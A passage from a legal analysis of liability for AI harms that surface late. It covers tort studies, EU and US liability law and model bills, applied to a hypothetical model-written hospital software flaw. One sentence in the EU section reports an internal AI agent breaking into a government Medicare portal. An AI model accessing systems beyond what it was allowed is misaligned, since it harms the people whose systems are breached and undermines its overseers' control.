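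An AI company could use the same strategy by releasing its riskiest models through a subsidiary with few assets. This would be hard with the most expensive models, which need investors, computers and staff that a subsidiary cannot easily hide. It would be much easier for a company that fine-tunes open models, because the work is cheap and the company could close after a few years. Liability rules that target fine-tuners may therefore attract defendants who cannot pay.

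Toxic spills provide more detailed evidence on how liability affects the care companies take. After Congress passed Superfund, many states adopted their own versions, some with strict liability and some with negligence. Alberini and Austin (1998), in *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management*, compared spills reported to the EPA between 1987 and 1995. States with strict liability generally had 30% to 70% more spills than their level of industry would predict.

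States with more spills may have been more likely to adopt strict liability, so strict liability did not necessarily cause those extra spills. Alberini and Austin (1999) investigated this possibility using the number of people injured in chemical spills.

| Method | Injuries under strict liability, compared with negligence |
|---|---|
| Adjusting for industry, population and other differences | More than twice as many |
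| Also adjusting for fixed differences between states | About 40% more |
| Modelling why states adopted strict liability | About half as many |

The sign reversed in the last analysis because states with many past spills and injuries were more likely to adopt strict liability. Within the strict-liability states, injuries also fell by about 10% over five years. This result is plausible but uncertain, because past injuries may predict later injuries for reasons unrelated to the law, and Alberini and Austin could not calculate fully corrected margins of error for that model.

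Alberini and Austin concluded in the published version, *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (2002), that strict liability reduces the frequency and severity of spills, but that small firms are associated with more spills in strict-liability states. They suggest that small firms in those states may have specialised in riskier work. The number of small firms had not necessarily grown in response to the law, which counts somewhat against the idea that large companies created small firms to escape liability. In the earlier study, small plants' share of all plants rose only from 67% to 70% while almost half the states adopted strict liability.

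A chemical spill is sudden, and people usually know within hours where it came from. In the formula's terms, discounting is small, proof is likely and the company still exists. The spill studies are therefore better evidence that liability can prevent AI accidents that surface early than that it can prevent those that surface late. Late AI harm is more like the slow diseases that Ringleb and Wiggins studied, where companies had more to gain from avoiding payment.

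### Effects on innovation

Liability can also make companies withdraw useful products. In the late 1980s, patients began to have serious problems with jaw implants made by Vitek. After Vitek filed for bankruptcy in 1990, many patients sued DuPont, a much richer company that had supplied a polymer for the implants. Breast implants led to a similar wave of suits against silicone suppliers. Suppliers then began to withdraw from the whole implant market, including the supply of materials for heart valves and pacemakers.

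*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compares patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. It leaves out jaw and breast implants to measure the effect on companies whose products were not the subject of the lawsuits. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices. It also fell relative to implant patenting by foreign firms, which had better access to foreign suppliers, so a general loss of public trust in implants is unlikely to explain the whole decline.

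DuPont's innovation did not suffer noticeably, because implants were a small part of its business. Congress responded in 1998 with a law that exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or producing the implants. Patenting began to recover gradually four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, but they do not weigh this against the injuries those devices might have caused.

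They suggest that something similar could happen in AI, where a few large suppliers serve many small firms that might go bankrupt after an accident. The developer of a general-purpose model is in a position like DuPont's. If hospitals brought in a tiny share of its revenue but a large share of its lawsuits, it might forbid medical use. An open-weight developer may earn nothing from hospital software, so it has even less reason to accept the risk. However, it can withhold only future models.

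The comparison is weaker on fault, because DuPont sold a general material that another company made into an implant, while the model in the test case wrote the faulty code itself. An exemption like the one in the 1998 law might not protect the model's developer, because writing the code looks a lot like taking part in the product's design.

Lawsuits against the companies that make the products seem to have narrower effects. Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. Major lawsuits lasted about seven years on average, and while one was active, the defendant was about 40% less likely to apply to the FDA to introduce a new product in the same category. Other companies in that category also introduced fewer products, but the effect did not spread to related categories and disappeared after the suit ended. Patenting did not slow, and the devices that companies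 introduced during and after litigation were safer than earlier ones.

Other research finds that more liability can encourage innovation, because companies invest in safer designs. A 1993 study by Viscusi and Moore found that large American firms with higher liability insurance costs also spent more on research and development, relative to their size. Later work by Galasso and Luo found that medical device patenting fell in states that had reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits, presumably because doctors had less reason to buy safer equipment.

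These studies give little support to the claim that liability generally stops innovation, but they do justify concern about suppliers that earn little from a risky use and can easily abandon it. The effect of liability may also be harder to contain in AI, because one general-purpose model serves many industries. Seven years of litigation would outlast several generations of AI models, though an AI company can presumably release a safer model faster than a manufacturer can redesign a heart valve.

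### Dividing care between developers and deployers

Both the developer of an AI system and the person who uses it can prevent harm. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) models how liability affects each of them. The user must choose between a safe activity and a risky one that causes serious harm if conditions are bad, and the AI system recommends one of them. The recommendation is always correct when the system is reliable and has a 50% chance of being correct otherwise. A system that is reliable 80% of the time is therefore right 90% of the time.

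The developer can spend money to make the system more reliable, but the user cannot see how much it has spent. The user can pay to check the system's work, which catches some but not all errors. If the user is liable for harm to third parties, he has the right incentives to check and to choose the right activity, but the developer has too little reason to invest in reliability. Making the developer liable leads it to invest more but gives the user less reason to check.

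De Chiara and colleagues find that making users liable is better only when it is critical to get them to check the technology. Once the technology is accurate enough, checking adds little and the developer should be liable. Before then, a modest improvement in accuracy can do harm, because it may persuade users to stop checking while checking is still worthwhile. Developers can also invest less in accuracy when users are better at checking.

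In the test case, the firm's reviewers checked the code in 2029 and overlooked a missing permission check. Making the firm liable would have encouraged them to review more carefully, while making the developer liable would have encouraged more testing before January 2027. If the best rule changes as models improve, courts hearing late claims may judge them by the wrong rule. A court in 2036 might be used to reliable models and place the whole loss on the developer, even though human review was still essential when the firm built its software. A firm that expected this in 2029 would have had less reason to review the code. Courts should therefore divide the loss according to what each party could usefully have done at the time.

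The firm's incentive to check also depends on whether it expects to survive. De Chiara and colleagues cite a 2005 finding by Hay and Spier that it can be desirable to make a manufacturer pay any damages its customers cannot. Under such a rule, the firm would pay the patients first and the developer would cover any shortfall. The firm would still have a reason to review its code, and the developer would have a reason to consider, before publishing the weights, what might happen if someone was hurt after the companies using them had closed.

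## How current laws and bills would treat a late-surfacing harm

The European Union has rewritten its product liability law to cover AI. In the United States, a Senate bill and two model bills for state legislatures would create new liability for AI developers. The EU law and the US bills lead to very different results in the test case, partly because of how they word their provisions on dates. To apply European law, we assume that the firm, the hospital and the patients are in an EU country, and that the developer offered the weights there in January 2027.

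### What the European directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires member states to make manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, whether or not they were careful. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products that first reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the original date of 9 December, which had left products launched that day under neither directive. The model in the test case is released a few weeks after the cutoff, so the new rules cover it. A model released in November 2026 stays under the old rules, even if it first hurts someone in 2035.

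Under the new rules, software is a product whether people install it or use it over the internet, and the directive's recitals (its explanatory introduction) give AI systems as an example. American courts have not settled whether software is a product. The directive excludes information and "the mere source code of software". A developer might argue that published weights are also excluded because they are only a file of numbers. The patients would answer that people run weights like any other program.

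A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and a security hole can make it defective. The hospital software clearly fails this test, so the firm is liable as its manufacturer. The developer's liability is less clear, because the patients' injuries came from code the model had written. The maker of a defective component is liable along with the maker of the finished product, but the model was never part of the hospital software. The patients would have to argue that the model is itself a defective product, like a faulty machine tool that turns out weak brake parts. This argument is reasonable, because the directive requires only that the defective product caused the damage, but the courts have yet to consider it.

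The attackers' crime would not help either company. Under the directive, a third party's act does not reduce a manufacturer's liability if a defect also caused the damage. The recitals include the example of someone exploiting a security vulnerability. A licence disclaiming all responsibility would not protect the companies, because contracts cannot limit liability to an injured person.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost private data. The hospital therefore could not recover its own losses. The victim of the stolen bank login probably could not recover anything either, because the directive does not cover purely financial loss.

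### Free models and modified models

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Uploading such software to an open repository does not in itself put it on the market, and supply by a non-profit is normally non-commercial. But supply can be commercial even at no charge. A university that posts a model's weights is probably exempt, while a company that gives a model away to attract customers to its cloud computing probably is not. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, tentatively takes a similar view of free tools on a company's website. He writes as a small Austrian software maker and thinks the directive matters more to businesses like his than the EU's AI Act does.

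The exemption may also not apply if a developer publishes a model's weights but keeps its training code secret or restricts how people may use the model. It is meant for software whose source code is open and which anyone may use, change and share.

If the developer is exempt, the firm bears the loss alone, because a manufacturer that builds exempt software into a commercial product is liable for its defects. This encourages the firm to test free models before using them, but it also makes the patients' compensation depend on a company that may have closed by 2036. Member states may, but need not, set up compensation funds for such cases, preferably without public money.

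For products from outside the EU, the importer and any authorised representative in the EU are liable as well as the manufacturer. A downloaded model may have neither an importer nor a representative. The patients could then turn to a distributor, which becomes liable if it cannot name, within a month, a responsible company in the EU or the distributor that supplied it. It is uncertain whether a site that merely hosts free files is a distributor. If it is, it might have to pay for harm caused by a Chinese developer's model, since naming the Chinese developer would not be enough.

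Anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it becomes a manufacturer too. Unless product safety rules set a different threshold, a modification is substantial only if the original risk assessment did not foresee it and it changes or increases the danger. The developer of an open-weight model expects people to fine-tune it, so routine fine-tuning may not count as substantial. Whether it does matters little to the patients, because the firm is already liable for the hospital software. The developer could still escape liability by proving that the flaw probably did not exist when it published the weights, but that would be difficult because other companies' programs are missing the same check.

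A manufacturer loses this defence if the defect is a lack of safety updates that it could have supplied. A company that hosts its own model can supply them. An open-weight developer cannot install an update on anyone's computer, and the recitals exclude liability where installation is beyond the manufacturer's control. In the test case, updating the model would not have changed the hospital's code.

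### Evidence and undiscoverable defects

European claimants normally have less access to a defendant's files than American claimants do. Under the directive, once the patients have made their claim plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence in its possession. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. But the developer has no general duty to keep the evidence. If it deleted its 2026 test results in 2030, it couldn't disclose them in a later lawsuit.

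The patients get more help from a rule for complex cases. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the defendant must then disprove it. The recitals mention machine learning, and claimants do not have to explain how a model works internally. The rule makes proof meaningfully easier in countries whose courts usually demand a high degree of probability, but it would add little under the ordinary American standard of more than 50%.

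The larger benefit is that the developer's carelessness no longer matters. In the earlier example, there was a 67% chance that the model caused the harm, but only a 33% chance that the developer's carelessness did. The 33% figure would defeat a negligence claim, but it is irrelevant under the directive.

The directive's version of the state-of-the-art defence, the "development risk defence", requires the manufacturer to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available. The defence would fail in the test case but would probably succeed if the flaw had been undiscoverable in 2027.

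For products that stay under the manufacturer's control, knowledge gained after release also counts. Control includes the ability to supply updates, so the patients could argue that an open-weight developer stays in control as long as it can post new versions. The developer would reply that it lost control of each copy when someone downloaded it. If the patients won that argument, the developer would have to show that the flaw remained undiscoverable for years after January 2027.

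Member states can abolish or restrict this defence, within limits. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) lists nine states that had chosen to keep it, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. Finland's draft law has no such defence, so patients hurt by the same undiscoverable flaw could win their case in Finland but lose it in Sweden.

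### Three, ten and twenty-five years

The three-year limitation period starts only when the claimant knows, or should know, of the damage, the defect and the identity of a liable company. This is one of the most generous discovery rules in this area, but a separate "expiry period", which works like a statute of repose, removes much of the benefit.

| Deadline | When it starts | Last date to sue the developer | Last date to sue the firm |
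|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Discovery of damage, defect and defendant | June 2039 | June 2039 |
| 10 years | The product reaches the market | January 2037 | 2039 |
| 25 years, for slow injuries only | The product reaches the market | January 2052 | 2054 |

The patients must meet both the three-year deadline and whichever expiry period applies to them. The longer expiry period is for people who could not sue within ten years because their injury was latent, and the recitals refer to symptoms that are slow to emerge according to medical evidence. That does not cover the patients in the test case, who knew at once that they were hurt but not what had caused it, so they have until January 2037 to sue the developer. A patient whose kidneys slowly failed after years of slightly excessive doses could have until 2052.

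The patients might have more time, because the ten-year limit does not end a claim if the injured person has begun proceedings against "an economic operator" that can be liable. Read literally, that phrase might mean that a suit against the firm in December 2036 also preserves the claim against the developer. The developer would object that each company's expiry period protects that company, and that a different reading would expose it to claims it had never heard of.

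Substantial modifications, including those that result from an AI system's continuous learning, restart the ten-year period, but ordinary updates do not. This rule avoids some of the American arguments about helicopter parts. It does not settle whether each downloaded copy of the weights has its own starting date or all copies share the date of first release.

### National laws and the missing negligence rules

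A directive does not by itself let one private party sue another, so the patients would rely on their own country's law implementing it. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt such a law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from less than four months before the deadline, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps and five had made no known progress.

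Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, according to Januschewsky, but Austria still had no government bill on 4 December. A Swedish parliamentary committee has endorsed a law that would take effect on 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026).

Such delays could affect the test case. If a country's law started in March 2027 and covered only later releases, a model published that January might fall under the old rules. The patients could then have to seek compensation from the state because it missed the deadline. Countries also differ on proof. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", and that the courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

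The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, separate from the product rules, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for new legislation. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. But the AI Act regulates how companies build and sell AI, not how injured patients are compensated.

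The critics have a stronger case on harm that occurs before a product reaches the market. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, wants a liability law that covers the testing and development of AI. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents with AI agents have intensified the debate about harm during testing. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal was an internal system. If a similar agent injured someone in Europe, its developer could argue that it never put the agent on the market.

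### The AI LEAD Act

In the United States, Democratic Senator Dick Durbin and Republican Senator Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) in September 2025. The Senate sent the bill to the Judiciary Committee, and the Congressional Record (2025) printed its full text. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

The bill would let injured people sue developers in federal court within four years of the day they discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. It sets no final cut-off, and for children the four years would not start before they turned 18. The patients in the test case could sue until June 2040, and the one who was ten at the time of the attack could sue until March 2045. State statutes of repose would not stop them because, unlike the landowners in the CTS case, they would have a claim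 under federal law.

The bill would also apply to any suit filed after its enactment, even if the conduct and the harm came earlier. The sponsors, Durbin and Hawley, make the same point in almost the same words in their summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, so a court could hardly doubt their intention. If Congress passed the bill in 2038, the patients would still have two years to sue over a release in 2027. Constitutional limits on retroactive laws would remain in force, but the developer would be paying for harm from its own model.

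A claimant could win by proving careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. To prove careless design, the claimant would usually have to identify a reasonable alternative, such as further training on secure code. The developer would be liable for an unreasonably dangerous defect even if it had taken all possible care, and the bill does not expressly require the claimant to identify an alternative design in such cases. Courts would have to decide whether claimants could avoid identifying an alternative simply by calling a design flaw a dangerous defect.

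The bill's warning provision is weaker than some existing state law. The claimant must prove that the developer knew of the risk, or should have foreseen it, when the product left its control, which for open weights is the day of publication. A developer that received a hundred reports of missing permission checks in 2030 would have no duty under this part of the bill to pass them on. But the bill would leave stronger state protections in place, so the patients could add a state claim for failure to warn after release.

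### When the deployer stands in

Under the bill's most unusual provision, a deployer may be liable to the same extent as the developer if the developer is insolvent, beyond the court's reach or otherwise unable to answer for the harm. The deployer can then try to recover the money from the developer, though that right is worth little against a bankrupt company.

In the test case, the firm is the model's deployer because it used the model to write its software. If the model's developer had closed, the firm could be liable in its place. If the firm had closed too, the patients might be able to sue the hospital. The bill's definition of an AI system covers almost any software that uses "algorithmic or computational methods" to help people make decisions. The hospital software would probably qualify, which would make the firm its developer and the hospital its deployer. The patients would then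 have a defendant as long as the model's developer, the firm or the hospital still existed.

The hospital could fairly object that it could not inspect the code and had done nothing wrong. But the rule gives it a reason to buy from suppliers with enough money or insurance to cover claims, which no rule aimed at defunct companies can do. The rule could also put small developers and free models at a disadvantage, because a cautious hospital might buy only from the largest companies.

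The bill would require foreign developers to appoint a US agent to receive legal papers, and the Attorney General could ask a court to bar those that refused from offering their products. An injunction would not remove copies that people had already downloaded. Appointing an agent also would not give the patients any assets to seize, so the deployer's liability would probably matter more than the developer's.

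Another provision needs redrafting because it contradicts itself. When both developer and deployer contributed to the harm, each may be jointly and severally liable "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Joint and several liability makes each company liable for the whole loss, but the quoted words limit each to its own share. If the patients lost $12 million and a court held each company responsible for half, either company might owe $12 million or $6 million, depending on which part of the sentence the court gave more weight.

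The bill's retroactive reach is also open to objection because, together with the broad definition, it could expose makers of ordinary software to new claims over products they sold decades ago. This objection would be much weaker if the sponsors limited the definition to systems that learn from data, or exempted old releases whose developers had taken reasonable care.

### The ARCH Act and its five-year window

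In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a model bill for states to adopt. Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act) would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophes. Neither careful testing nor a model's unexpected behaviour would be a defence. The bill would have legal force only in states that pass it.

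Claimants would have six years from the day they discovered, or should have discovered, the injury, even if they did not yet know its cause. Someone who took seven years to trace a known injury to a model would therefore be too late. The patients in the test case would have until March 2039 to sue, two years and nine months after the researcher's discovery.

For a developer to be liable for a model with open weights, the catastrophic harm must also be "reasonably foreseeable" and occur within five years of the release. The window for the 2027 model closes in January 2032, 14 months before the attack. The lawsuit can come after the window closes. If people suffered hidden injuries in 2031 and discovered them in 2040, they could sue until 2046.

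A general clause in the same section might fill this gap. It makes a frontier developer strictly liable for "all catastrophic harm" from a frontier model, with no window or foreseeability test. The bill also counts companies that release weights as part of the "chain of development", whose members are jointly liable. The open-weight clause does not state that it is the only basis for suing over open weights, and it could have a separate purpose, such as covering weaker models derived from a released one.

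Courts usually prefer a specific provision to a general one, though, and they avoid readings that make part of a statute pointless. If the general clause already covered every open-weight release, the five-year limit would have almost no effect, so a court would probably apply the limit. The wording of the open-weight clause gives little help because it refers to a "high-capability" model, a term the bill never properly defines. The legislature could settle the question either way with one sentence.

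If the five-year window applies, the bill is more lenient towards developers that publish their weights, and so cannot recall their models, than towards developers that host their models, whose liability has no five-year limit. This would give a developer worried about late claims a reason to publish its weights, as the lack of logs already can. The best defence of the window is that insurers need an end date to set a price, and that an open-weight developer cannot reduce the danger after release. But that developer chose a release it could not reverse, and five years is short for a risk whose worst effects may come late.

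### What counts as a catastrophe

The bill would not cover the patients anyway, because only a few people were hurt. It covers only catastrophes, meaning at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. An attack on hospitals across a state might meet the last test, but an attack on one hospital probably would not.

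The bill counts deaths and injuries toward its threshold of 100 if they come from a single event or from the operation of one developer's models "over any twelve (12) month period". Suppose a model sets drug doses slightly too high, and each year of use eventually kills 60 people. Ten years of use would cause 600 deaths, but the bill would not apply, even though it would cover an accident that killed 100 people in a day.

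The twelve-month period seems to cover when the models operated rather than when people died. If one year of use caused 150 deaths from a slow disease over the following decade, a court could therefore count them all together. But property damage must itself exceed $1 billion within twelve months. A legislature that wanted to cover slow harm could count all the victims of one model or one flaw, however long the injuries took to appear.

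A company counts as a developer only if it has carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations and develops, maintains or controls a model capable of causing a catastrophe. Better algorithms keep reducing the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability, so a model trained below the threshold could still be dangerous.

The bill could still cover such a model, because the threshold applies to the company. One sufficiently large training run brings in all of a company's dangerous models, including the small ones. Companies that never do a run of that size fall outside the bill. Suppose a dangerous model takes 9 × 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026, and training becomes three times as efficient each year. By 2029 a newcomer could train an equally dangerous model with about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, a third of the threshold. The threshold is in square brackets so that each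 state can choose its own, but any fixed number would become outdated in the same way.

The alternative is to decide whether the law applies by the model's capabilities alone. That would correspond more closely to the danger, but developers would find it harder to know in advance whether the law covered them. After a catastrophe, almost any model that had caused it would meet the capability test.

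The bill also limits liability under the act to frontier developers. Firms that build products on a model are exempt, though they could still face claims under other laws. The bill excludes developers whose contribution was too remote in time, and a defendant would rely heavily on that exception in a case that surfaced after fifteen years.

### A companion bill for ordinary injuries

The institute's other model bill fits the test case much better. Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would make powerful general-purpose models products under state law and treat their harmful outputs as the product of the model. This would settle the European question about the machine tool, because code that the model wrote would count. The bill sets no minimum number of victims.

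The definition of a frontier developer uses almost the same two conditions as the ARCH Act but requires only one of them. A company is therefore covered if it develops a model that can cause death or serious injury when operating without meaningful human control, however little computing power the company used. A model that writes hospital software might well meet that standard.

The developer could escape liability by proving that someone else substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning does not count as a substantial alteration, and neither does any change that the developer should have known the release would make possible. The second exclusion makes this defense harder for open-weight developers to use, because they can expect people to remove safeguards.

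The bill keeps each state's existing tests for defects, so most claimants would still have to prove something close to careless design. Courts would also consider how the developer tested the model and whether people could realistically control it. Following the state of the art would count in the developer's favour but would not be a complete defence.

The bill would cover any harm that occurred after it took effect, regardless of when the developer released the model. If a state passed it in 2030, it would cover the 2033 attack even though the release came earlier. The ARCH Act has no such clause, so courts would probably not apply it to earlier releases. The companion bill would also make developers keep their test results and logs for at least six years after release, and let a court draw conclusions against developers that failed to produce them. In the test case, that duty could end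 in January 2033, two months before the attack.

The companion bill contains no time limit, so state limitation periods and statutes of repose would still apply. Under a ten-year cut-off like North Carolina's, the patients would again have only until January 2037 to sue. A legislature could improve the bill considerably by adding the AI LEAD Act's time limit and requiring the records to be kept for as long as claims were possible.

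### Federal override of state law

Congress could make both model bills irrelevant by overriding state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump used an executive order to direct the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state's negligence law, so a general override would need an act of Congress.

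Supporters of an override argue that companies cannot follow fifty sets of rules and that one large state should not set policy for the whole country. These arguments support uniform rules more than they support having no rules. If Congress removed state claims without creating a federal one, the patients might have nobody to sue, and the developer would have even less incentive to prevent such harm.

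How much state law survived would depend on the wording of the federal override. An override aimed only at laws written for AI would block the two model bills but leave ordinary negligence and product liability alone. A ban on every state rule that "regulates" AI models would be more dangerous for claimants, because developers could argue that an award of damages regulates their conduct. Chief Judge Sannes accepted similar reasoning when she struck down New York's climate law. Congress would also have to decide how to treat people who had already been hurt but did not yet know why.

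The AI LEAD Act would displace state laws only where they conflict with it, and states could still adopt stronger protections. Claimants would therefore have the Act's protections as a minimum in every state, but companies would not get the single set of rules they want.

### The test case under each law

The table assumes that each bill became law before the attack and applies the European rules to European patients. For the European directive, it also assumes that the developer's release was commercial.

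| Law or bill | Who is liable | Is fault necessary? | Time limit | Reach to past releases | Result for the patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State negligence law today | Whoever was careless | Yes | Varies by state | Not needed: the duty of care already exists | In some states they are too late; elsewhere they must prove carelessness |
| European directive | The firm, and probably the developer | No, but the product must be defective | 3 years from discovery, and 10 years from release (25 for slow injuries) | None before 9 December 2026 | They can sue the developer until January 2037 and the firm until 2039 |
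| AI LEAD Act | The developer and the firm, or a deployer in their place | Not for a dangerous defect | 4 years from discovery of the harm and its cause | Full, even if the harm is past | They can sue until June 2040 |
| ARCH Act | Frontier developers only | No | 6 years from discovery of the injury; for open weights, harm within 5 years of release | Probably none | Nothing: too few victims, and probably 14 months too late |
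| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Developer, distributors and deployers that helped cause the harm | Usually something close to it | Set by each state | Covers old releases if the harm comes later | They can sue if the state's time limits allow it |
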